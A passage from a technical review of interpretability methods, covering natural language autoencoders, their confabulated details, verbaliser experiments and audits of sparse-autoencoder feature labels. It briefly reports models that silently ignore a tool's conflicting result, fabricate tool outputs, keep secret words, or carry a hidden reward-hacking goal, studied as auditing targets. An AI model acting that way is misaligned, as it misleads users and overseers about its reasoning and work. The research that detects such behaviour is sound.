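This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French before reconstruction. FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

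### How often the descriptions contain false details

The false details can be specific. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, the NLA's description included the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was nowhere in the text. Its description of a passage about Korean historical records included a false reference to a mention of the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the Korean title of the annals of the Joseon dynasty, which is close to the passage's subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations. They found that most false claims were related to the text, and that claims about its themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations.

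They describe the rate of false claims as substantial and roughly flat over training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give figures for four of the released NLAs. They had a language model split each description into separate claims and decide whether the source text supported each claim, contradicted it or did neither. To test whether the descriptions were informative, they also had a language model read one and choose the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

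| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they take up | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

An unsupported claim may still be true. If a description includes a guess that a text comes from a blog, for example, the text may not show whether the guess is right. The percentages are therefore upper estimates of how many claims were false, and they depend on an automated judge. But many claims were plainly wrong. For a text giving the rapper Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description listed Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. It was still correct that the text was stating somebody's real name, which is probably why such descriptions are good enough to identify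 the continuation.

When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead found that the rate of false claims stayed flat with more training. The two groups used different target models, judges and definitions of a bad claim, and it isn't clear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

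Because of these errors, Anthropic's summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), recommends checking factual claims against the text, reading descriptions for their themes, and confirming a finding by independent methods before trusting it. The paper adds that a claim deserves more weight if it recurs across tokens. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which also appeared at earlier positions were more likely to be true. However, recurrence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same verbaliser wrote all ten descriptions from closely related activations. If the verbaliser tends to mention a particular king whenever a text concerns Korean history, that claim would also recur, even if it were false.

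Confirmation by another method is more convincing. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers then traced which SAE features contributed to the output, and the results supported this by showing that the earlier answer had outweighed the tool's result. Checking the descriptions against the transcript could not have settled the question, because the claim was about the model's reasoning. All the measured rates of confabulation are for claims about the text, and claims about reasoning may be more or less reliable.

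### Why good reconstructions tolerate false claims

A false detail can help the reconstructor. The name of the wrong Korean king still suggests Korean history, so an activation rebuilt from it may be close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. On average, deleting true claims worsened reconstruction most, deleting false but relevant ones worsened it less, and deleting unrelated ones worsened it least. The differences were too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

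*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests how well reconstruction separates a true description from a false one. Reconstruction matched every description to its own activation when the alternatives described other activations. When the alternative was a fluent version of the true description with one, two or four claims falsified, reconstruction identified the true description in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

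The geometry accounts for much of this. Falsifying a claim moves the reconstructed vector almost at right angles to its existing error. If the reconstruction already misses by a distance $D$ and moves sideways by a small amount $s$, its new distance is

$$\sqrt{D^2 + s^2} \approx D + \frac{s^2}{2D}$$

With $D = 10$ and $s = 1$, the distance rises only from 10 to about 10.05. In the study, a false but fluent account increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while substituting the account of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Reinforcement learning therefore strongly rewards the verbaliser for describing the right activation, but hardly rewards it for getting each detail right.

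Lek and colleagues identify a further weakness. All the vectors have length 1, so the squared error between an activation $H$ and a reconstruction $u$ is $2 - 2\,H \cdot u$. If $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the smallest possible expected error is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert$$

A description gets credit only if it changes the average of the possible activations. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west with equal probability. A description that narrows this to north or south rules out half the possibilities, but the average is zero before and after, so the description gets no credit. The researchers replaced the reconstructor with one that receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. Knowing "north or south" now helps, because the noisy copy often shows which of the two is right. On the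 three models they trained, this lowered the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support from between 78% and 84% to between 61% and 73%, with little loss of useful information.

Another approach is to reward accuracy directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text, reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised one mentioned an academic event, "likely university setting". An explainer that labels the money feature "numbers" likewise gives up detail to avoid error. Adding the reward only for a short final phase improved accuracy substantially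 with little extra vagueness.

### The privileged-information objection

A description can be accurate without revealing anything about the target model, because the verbaliser might recover the input text from the activation and then answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) investigated this possibility in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal state but not by prompting the model.

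Patchscopes and LIT are two older methods for answering questions about activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model with no special training, while LIT trains the verbaliser on questions and answers. Both were tested on questions about general facts, such as a country's currency. On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same Llama model also averaged 64% when given the text and no activations. Ministral 8B scored 68% from the text alone, and both verbalisers did worse. A high score on these questions therefore isn't evidence that a verbaliser has learned anything from the activations beyond what is in the text.

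Li and colleagues also showed that the activations contain enough information to recover the input text. They trained another model to reconstruct it from the activations at one layer, then had an ordinary Llama model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method matched or beat LIT at the same layer on four of the six question types.

In their most direct test, they taught a target model biographies of people who don't exist, so a verbaliser that had not seen the biographies would have to get the answers from the activations. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, LIT named the person's country correctly 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts between people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When both the people and the facts were pure fantasy, neither verbaliser answered any question correctly, although the target had learned the answers.

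They then taught the fantasy facts to the verbaliser instead of the target. LIT gave the taught answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since their larger fantasy dataset had at most ten possible answers to each question. Even so, the facts could only have come from the verbaliser.

Another possible cause of the failure on the fantasy facts is that the activations contained little information about them. In the larger dataset, a simple classifier trained on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. A model that has learned a fact may not be representing it at the moment a researcher reads the activation.

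These experiments predate NLAs, so they don't test them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all their main accuracy tests, which they use to compare NLAs with each other. They also report a harder test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that grades its answers. Its training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of those biases. When researchers gave the model prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?", the NLA's descriptions sometimes named the study. According to Anthropic, an auditor with access to the NLA but not the training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other tools.

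Oxford doesn't appear in the prompt, so the verbaliser can't have produced this result by recovering the input. The result could still come from the verbaliser's own knowledge, because the researchers made it from a copy of the altered Haiku, which had been trained on text about the study. Running the same verbaliser on activations from an unaltered Haiku would help test this. If it still named the study, the description would be coming from the verbaliser's own knowledge.

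Bazzani and Mossing provide more recent evidence that bears on the objection, though they didn't write it as a reply. They gave documents to the open model Qwen3-8B and asked it for the author's age, the author's native language or the period of the writing, after removing documents that gave the answer away. They then asked the same questions with NLA descriptions of Qwen's activations in place of the documents. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

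This shows that the descriptions are more than a poor copy of the text, but not where the extra information came from. The verbaliser had been trained on summaries by a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and may have learned to make inferences that Qwen doesn't normally make. Qwen also received many descriptions of each document, drawn from several positions. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the documents contained clues to the answers.

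The descriptions also do not seem to help much in predicting what a model would have done under different conditions. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

### Verbalising SAE features

An activation at one token is a mixture of features. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained verbalisers to describe one feature at a time, using its decoder direction $d_i$ instead of examples. While a Gemma 3 model processes a fixed prompt asking for an explanation, they add the direction to its activations at one layer:

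$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations, and $\alpha$, normally 0.2, sets the strength. They then train the later layers to write the feature's label. The training labels came from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, and a language model filtered out the unreliable ones.

The best verbaliser used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma and 48,000 training labels. Its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's on 52% and 56% of the features in two test sets of 1,000, and on 81% in a set of 200 that the SAE's training method had given priority. Without this training, the same model's labels agreed on less than 3%. Agreement was much lower for smaller models and later layers, falling to 4% in the worst case.

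Meng and colleagues acknowledge that matching Neuronpedia's label doesn't prove a label correct. Neuronpedia's labels come from top activating examples, so a verbaliser that labelled the money feature "British politics" would score well if Neuronpedia had made the same mistake. A label that differs from Neuronpedia's isn't always wrong, either. Neuronpedia labelled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbaliser wrote "forever", the word that activated the feature most strongly in every example.

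This method also loses the main advantage of an NLA, that people can check its claims against a text, because a decoder direction has no source text. The filter also kept only features whose examples shared a coherent pattern, so the agreement scores can't measure how often the verbaliser would invent a label for a feature with no clear meaning.

Another experiment in the study suggests that this could happen. The researchers reversed some directions by making $\alpha$ negative. A feature's activation in a standard SAE is never negative, so the feature never adds the reversed direction. The verbaliser still produced ordinary-looking labels: "lessons learned" became "lesson plan", and "accessing information or services" became "to do". Meng and colleagues take the related meanings as evidence that the verbaliser is sensitive to the direction's sign. These results also show that a sensible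 label doesn't prove that the direction belongs to a feature. Labelling random directions would be a counterpart to the random-text test.

### Planted answers may be too simple

Researchers can also plant a concept inside a language model. Bazzani and Mossing used 20 versions of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word, and had a judge guess the word from an NLA's description. In another test, they added the direction for a known concept to Qwen's activations and checked whether the description mentioned it. They also gave Qwen tasks with a broken tool, kept the cases in which it made up a result without saying so, and had a judge look for signs of fabrication in the NLA's descriptions. On transcripts with no fabrication, the judge reported such signs about 1% of the time, which is a direct measure of the false-alarm rate for one narrow kind of claim.

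A good result on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a good result on another. All the scores rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the NLAs kept improving at revealing secret words and planted concepts, but became worse at identifying the period of a text or the method Qwen had used to solve a mathematics problem. Choosing an NLA by its success with planted concepts could therefore lead to one that is worse at describing reasoning.

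Planted concepts are also unusually clean, whereas a real feature may have mixed meanings and arbitrary gaps. Bazzani and Mossing left out xylophones because adding the xylophone direction didn't make Qwen talk about them. This was reasonable, since the test needs a known answer, but it leaves only concepts with a name and a clear effect. The functions in *FIND* similarly follow rules that a person could write down.

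Explainers probably do better on planted rules than on real features. But some planted rules are arbitrary, whereas a language model's features come from patterns in text that the explainer has probably learned too, which could make them easier to explain. A more realistic benchmark would plant rules with the faults of real features, including irrelevant topics that dominate the strongest examples, and count how often the explainer names the topic instead of the rule.

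## Audits of labels in use

Other researchers have checked labels already in use against the real features. Even without knowing the correct label, an auditor can collect text that fits the existing label and text that activates the feature, and count how often the label and the feature don't match.

### The best-scoring labels for GPT-2

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was an early audit of the neuron labels that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2. Only about 1,700 of those labels, 0.6% of the total, had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and the audit used a random sample of 300 of them.

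The researchers tested each label for precision and recall. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each one into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active on it. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered it. They checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

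Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. The neurons were inactive on more than a third of the text that their labels described, and half of the text that activated them fell outside the labels. Pairing labels with random neurons gave an F1 of 0.00, so GPT-4's labels contained information about their neurons. But among these 300 labels, a higher simulation score didn't go with a higher F1 (correlation −0.1). All the simulation scores were 0.8 or above, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation.

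Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a high simulation score. The score came from ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers doesn't activate the neuron, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the error leaves the score unchanged 99.5% of the time.

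Some of the errors were systematic. The label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" belonged to a neuron that responded about as strongly when the researchers replaced the adjectives with their opposites. They found at least six cases of this kind among 100 labels with recall errors. More often, the text a label missed formed a coherent topic unrelated to the label, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons. Much of the missing recall is therefore due to the neurons rather than to GPT-4's labelling. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero. Neurons often take small positive values, some of which may be noise that no label should have to cover.

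The second half of the audit tested whether neurons affect the model's output in the way their label implies. For example, to test a group of neurons labelled "years", the researchers would run GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2000 is" and record those neurons' values, then run it on "The year after 2023 is" with the recorded values substituted. If the neurons carry the year in the prompt, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, they don't, or at least not in a way that the model uses for this task.

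Huang and colleagues made such swaps for six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, with two tasks for each concept and 256 pairs of prompts per task. They chose the neurons to swap in three ways: by GPT-4's score for the relevant label, at random, and by how closely a neuron's activity followed the relevant words.

On most tasks, the neurons selected by label had about the same effect as random ones. Number neurons had more effect than random ones but much less than neurons selected by their activity, so the layers did contain neurons with the right effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity matched best accounted for 80% of the total effect. Swapping a single neuron did not change the output in any task the researchers tried.

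This test is harsher than the one the labels were written for, since GPT-4 had to describe when a neuron is active, not what it does. But an engineer who used the labels to decide which neurons to edit would have done about as well by choosing at random. The weakness in the scoring still applies to current labels, but the error rates don't, because the model, the explainer and the use of raw neurons are all out of date.

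### Nineteen failures in fifty

Parkhamchuk and Payne audited a current pipeline during the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a research mentoring programme. They took the first 50 of about 16,000 SAE features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Delphi labelled them, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer, and the researchers obtained a human label for each feature for comparison. To pass, a label had to cover most of the feature's activity, be short, hold up when tested against edge cases meant to disprove it, have clear limits, and mention any obvious effect on the model's output. Nineteen labels (38%) failed.

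| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | "The phrase 'so far'", for a feature that experts found also responds to "thus far" and "to date" |
| Describes the input when the feature is mainly about the output | 7 | A label that missed how the feature anticipates a word to do with applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words listing days and times, for temporal information in formal event announcements |

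(The first example comes from their later comparison with experts, and may not be one of the seven.)

Only two of the 50 labels were simply false. Most of the other failures were incomplete or misstated the feature's scope. The rate of invented or spurious labels can therefore be fairly low even when the overall failure rate is 38%. What counts as a failure also depends on how the label is used. The seven labels that missed a feature's output may be the most serious failures for steering a model, but they may be good enough for searching a catalogue by topic.

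The label "short substrings" correctly describes the explainer's examples but misses the rule, which is that the tokens end in "u". Few English words end in "u", so many tokens that do are likely to be fragments of longer words or names. But "ka", "ki" and "ko" are also short substrings, and a tester could expose the mistake by comparing them with "ku". In terms of precision and recall, the label is too broad. It is also spurious, because length has nothing to do with when the feature is active. Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute the mistake to current models' difficulty with patterns of letters. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 made most of its mistakes on labels about spelling for the same reason, since models process tokens rather than individual characters.

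In the other case, the explainer labelled a feature as responding to the preposition "on" when the feature responded to nouns related to television. The two often appear together, in phrases such as "on television" and "on TV". Finding out which one the feature responds to requires text that contains only one of them, such as "on the table" or "she bought a television".

Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 had labelled a neuron "days of the week" but missed the importance of the preposition "on". The neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and it was inactive on days of the week without "on" in front of them.

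### An agent and a group of experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to avoid these failures. It used the same Claude model but could look at weaker activations, write its own test sentences, see which words a feature made more likely, and turn the feature up while the model wrote. It could also score a draft label and revise it. One of its tests changed only the element named in the current hypothesis, and another was designed to disprove the hypothesis.

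The agent corrected some labels, including the one about "on". It also tested sentences about music videos and found that a feature responded to recorded evidence, not to the word "video". But over 27 features it did no better than Delphi. The researchers also had interpretability experts write labels using Neuronpedia's feature pages, their own test prompts and steering, but these labels scored much worse.

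| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The embedding score uses a separate model to measure how similar the label is to the excerpts, so no scorer has to apply the label as a rule.

Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that the SAE limits how well labels can score. On this reading, many features are split, mixed or full of gaps, so no single sentence can describe them well, and better investigation can't raise the score. Some of their figures support this. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% for the five features with at least half of their activity on one token, compared with 76.7% for the five with the most scattered activity.

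Such a ceiling can't explain the experts' score of 58%, though, because Delphi reached 85% on the same features. Either the experts' labels were worse or the scorer couldn't use them.

The experts' label for the "so far" feature probably scored low because the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, misunderstood its wording. The experts wrote that the feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". This covers everything that Delphi's label does, but the experts' label got 59% for detection and Delphi's got 97.5%. If the score is balanced accuracy (the average of the share of activating excerpts accepted and the share of non-activating ones rejected), a scorer that rejected every non-activating excerpt would have accepted only 18% of the activating ones, and nothing in the label justifies rejecting the other 82%.

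The researchers suspect the scorer too. They think careful labels include qualifications for weaker activations, which make up over 98% of the total, and that the scorer has trouble applying these qualifications. An expert label about grammatical words in nonstandard uses held up in manual tests but scored 30.5% for detection. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the scorer seems to have applied the label in reverse. The nearly equal embedding scores also suggest that the experts' labels were about the right subjects, but that measure may be too coarse to separate good labels from mediocre ones.

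The experts' labels could also have been worse in some cases. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them better by their own five criteria, which the experts had written the labels to meet. A stronger model, or people who didn't know where each label came from, could check this independently by applying all three sets of labels to the same excerpts.

The detection score also shaped the agent's behaviour. For one feature, the agent tested four theories, then made 45 attempts to reword the label and gained about two percentage points. It seldom used steering, which could have shown how a feature affects the output, because the score did not reward it. For the feature that predicts words about applications, the experts' description of its effect scored 55%, while Delphi's description of its input scored 85.5%.

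A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent. Some of that advantage may be inflation from selecting the highest score.

### One sentence in two scripts

Most audits test a label on the same kind of text it was generated from. Karne (2026) asked whether labels about content still hold when the same content appears in another language or alphabet (*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*). If a feature is labelled "diseases and conditions", a reader would expect the feature to respond to a report of an infection in either English or Serbian.

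People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without losing anything, so a sentence can change script while its language, wording and meaning stay the same. Karne took 300 sentences from a set of professional translations and used them in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a paraphrase of each sentence, and native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected them where necessary.

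Karne used Gemma-3-27B and Neuronpedia's labels for features at four layers. A feature qualified for a sentence if it was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, which differ in language, script and wording, and if a language model classified its label as a claim about content. Karne then counted how often the qualifying features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

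| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed 30.1% of the Serbian versions on average, about four times the English rate. In the smallest model tested, Gemma-3-1B, the gap at the last layer was about ninefold. The same features missed between 77% and 96% of unrelated sentences, depending on the layer and language, so they were mostly responding to content.

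Karne describes the differences between languages as upper bounds because of how features qualified. Every feature had already responded to the English original, which the English paraphrase rewords, but features did not have to respond to Serbian to qualify. A feature that worked only in English and Russian would qualify easily and then fail every Serbian test, while one that worked only in English and Serbian could never qualify. Choosing features by their response to Serbian would have made the Serbian results look better.

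The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem, because neither script was used in the selection. At layer 53, the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48. Layer 16 showed no clear difference. Karne suggests that features respond best to the forms that were most common in a model's training data. English accounts for 40% to 45% of pages in a large public collection of web text, and Serbian for less than 0.3%. Serbian also appears online more often in Latin letters than in Cyrillic. The pattern fits this explanation, but the study didn't vary the training data.

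The procedure recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence. A feature that was active on the word "airport" but not at the closing full stop would count as a miss, and translation can move a word closer to or further from the end. This can't explain the difference between scripts, where the word order is identical, but it may affect the comparison between languages.

It is also unclear how much these results reflect the labels. The ratios between scripts were nearly the same for two different explainers, and they changed little when labels no longer had to be about content. The results therefore mainly describe the features, and they show what a correct label would have to mention. The living-room feature that ignored French was a similar case.

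A hand check of 60 misses found a second problem. Karne judged that 92% of the labels described their features' top examples at least partly, but that the named concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences the features had missed. In the rest, the feature had responded to the English and Russian versions of a sentence that didn't contain the concept. A feature labelled "emergency preparedness", for example, was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, so its label was incomplete regardless of the Serbian translation.

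### Features that ignore text like their own examples

When a text fits a label but doesn't activate the feature, either the label is too broad or the feature is unreliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separated these causes by testing features without labels. They showed 15 activating examples of a feature to GPT-4.1-mini, had it write ten similar texts, and measured the share that activated the feature, which they call its sensitivity. A money feature with a sensitivity of 0.3 would activate on only three of ten new sentences about prices, even if all ten closely resembled its examples.

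One audit sampled 10,000 features from a million-feature sparse autoencoder trained on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. It excluded features with too few examples and those that often stopped responding when the examples were cut short, which left 2,061. Of these, 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test. Even among those 1,347, 82 features (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less.

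With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 features may have scored low by chance. A feature that would respond to 70% of similar texts in the long run has a 15% chance of responding to five or fewer out of ten. The same feature would respond to two or fewer only about once in 600 tests, so chance is a less likely explanation for the 23.

GPT-4.1-mini might have written texts that missed the point of the examples, so Tian and colleagues had people compare new texts with a feature's examples without knowing where the new texts came from. The raters found 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. They rated all the texts written for other features as unrelated or only weakly related. This is good evidence that the generated texts were a fair test, but it doesn't prove that the features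 were arbitrary, because a feature may follow a rule that people can't see. For example, the raters would probably also have found ordinary base64 strings indistinguishable from ones that decode to text.

In early trials, Tian and colleagues found incidentally that GPT-4.1-mini's new texts were less likely to activate a feature when the prompt included the feature's automated label along with examples than when it included examples alone. After reading samples, they attributed this to labels that were too general.

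Most of the features in this study did well on sensitivity, although Parkhamchuk and Payne cite it as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. However, the filtering removed about four in five features and may have favoured simple ones. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider. A pipeline that scores labels on existing text won't detect poor sensitivity, because it never tests the similar texts that a feature fails to activate on.

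### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined individual features in Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They found that some labels were accurate. For example, a feature labelled as mentions of coffee responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and increasing its activation made the model name coffee as its favourite drink.

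Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the token "coff", so it was also active on "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature whose label mentioned Morocco responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also responded to a photographer's exposure settings.

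All three labels name one common meaning of a string of letters and omit the others. This barely lowers their detection scores. If "coffee" is 20 times as common as "coffin", about five of 100 activating excerpts will concern coffins, and missing them all lowers the score by about 2.5 percentage points. A tester who suspected that spelling was involved could check with one sentence about a coffin.

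A label can also be wrong about which word activates the feature. One feature was labelled "References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but it was active after "cup of" and "drank". It responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" alone. Drinks normally follow those phrases, so the top examples would all have fitted the label.

Ronge and colleagues also tested whether labels distinguish similar features. One layer had five features with labels about coffee, including "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". For each feature, they chose ten terms that should fit its label best. Only two of the five lists activated the intended feature most strongly, compared with an average of one expected by chance. Someone choosing a feature by these labels would therefore often choose the wrong one.

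The oddest case was a feature labelled as mentions of climate change that was active on more than 96% of all tokens. The label is almost no help in predicting when the feature is active, though the feature's strongest examples may well have been about climate change.

Ronge and colleagues say that their examples aren't representative. They searched for failures, so their study shows that these errors exist in labels that people use, but not how common they are. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to third-person singular verbs, but that texts written to fit this label didn't activate it. The feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper's examples don't show how common such errors are either, because it uses them to promote a new explainer.

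### Error rates without an agreed denominator

The audits that report rates have small samples. Parkhamchuk and Payne found 19 failures out of 50, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 52%. For the two factually wrong labels, the interval is about 1% to 13%, so such errors could be rare or affect an eighth of all labels. Their sample was also the first 50 features instead of a random 50, which would matter if label quality varied with feature number. Meng and colleagues found such a pattern in a newer Google SAE, where good labels were more common among low-numbered features.

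Auditors also have to decide which part of a pipeline caused an error. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained explainers on existing labels and used a language model to judge whether the new labels matched. People then examined 100 new labels that had received a score of zero. They attributed 27% of the mismatches to the new explainer, 43.5% to the original labels, 11% to the judge, and 18% to features that were active too rarely to predict. These figures describe the worst disagreements, not labels in general, but they show that treating the existing labels as correct would have wrongly blamed the explainer for most of these mismatches.

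The auditors' own judgement is harder to check. Tian and colleagues hid the origin of each text from their raters and included texts with known answers. Karne did the hand check alone and therefore reports no measure of agreement between raters. Karne also knew the layer and script of every miss. Human raters may see what they expect to see, and researchers have measured this bias directly.

The largest uncertainty comes from features that may have no correct label. Before training their verbaliser, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from a 262,000-feature SAE trained on Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the top examples had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was inaccurate for 22 of the remaining 45, an error rate of 49%. Counting every label on an incoherent feature as an error raises the rate to 88.5% across all 200.

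Both figures are valid, but for different purposes. Someone who wants to improve explainers should use the figure for the 45 coherent features, because no explainer could have found a good label for the others. Someone who searches Neuronpedia sees labels for all 200 and can't tell from the wording which 23 are good. Both figures depend on what the inspectors could see in the top examples. Some of the other 155 features may follow a rule that the inspectors missed, and some of the 23 "accurate" labels may be as misleading as "British politics".

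## Control runs on random networks and random features

The 155 incoherent features that Meng and colleagues found on Neuronpedia all had labels, so a labelling pipeline will describe features that have no visible pattern. A null control measures what scores such labels can get. Researchers run the whole pipeline on something with no learned features, usually a network with random weights, and compare the results with those from the trained network.

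### What follows when the scores match

In a demonstration in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomly weighted copy of BERT, an early language model. They correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were nominally significant, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted sentiment better than chance.

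A correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations, but it doesn't help when a result is well above chance and no better than a random network's. The paper therefore recommends using the random network's result as the baseline. For classifiers like this one, that baseline eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

The same reasoning applies to labels. Let $a$ be the share of the real network's labels that pass some score threshold, and $b$ the share that pass in the random network. An unknown share $\pi$ of the real network's features may be of a kind that would exist without training. If those features pass at the same rate as in the random network, their share of the passing labels is

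$$\frac{\pi b}{a} \le \frac{b}{a}$$

If 80% of labels pass in the real network and 20% pass in the random one, at most a quarter of the passing labels belong to such features. If the random network's rate is 78% instead, the limit rises to 97.5%, and a passing score is almost no evidence that training produced the feature. The true share could still be small, because $\pi$ could be small. Similar pass rates in the two networks also don't show that the features are worthless.

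The choice of what the control removes also matters. Researchers can randomise every weight, randomise one block of layers, rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained copy of the model. Randomising everything except the embeddings (the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer) shows how much of a result the embeddings already contained.

### Random transformers get similar scores

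Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this comparison on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and score the explanations. They compared five versions of each network.

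| Version | Change to the network | Fuzzing at 6.9B | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | None | Above chance | Rises in later layers |
| Fully randomised | Noise with the same mean and variance replaces every weight matrix | Overlaps with trained | Low |
| Randomised except embeddings | As above, but the input embeddings and output matrix stay as trained | Overlaps with trained | Low |
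| Step 0 | Pythia's own weights before any training | Overlaps with trained | Low |
| Noise input | Trained weights, but a new random vector replaces every token's embedding | Near chance | High throughout |

Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results in the cases that the researchers repeated.

The noise-input version is the closest of the five to a test for invented labels. Each occurrence of a word gets a different random vector, so no feature can respond consistently to a word or topic. Heap and colleagues built on Delphi, whose normal prompt requires a label, so the explainer presumably invented one for most of these features. Those labels scored near chance, so fuzzing can reject labels for features that have no pattern in the text. This implies that many of the labels from random transformers weren't invented, because they helped the scorer predict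 activity on real text.

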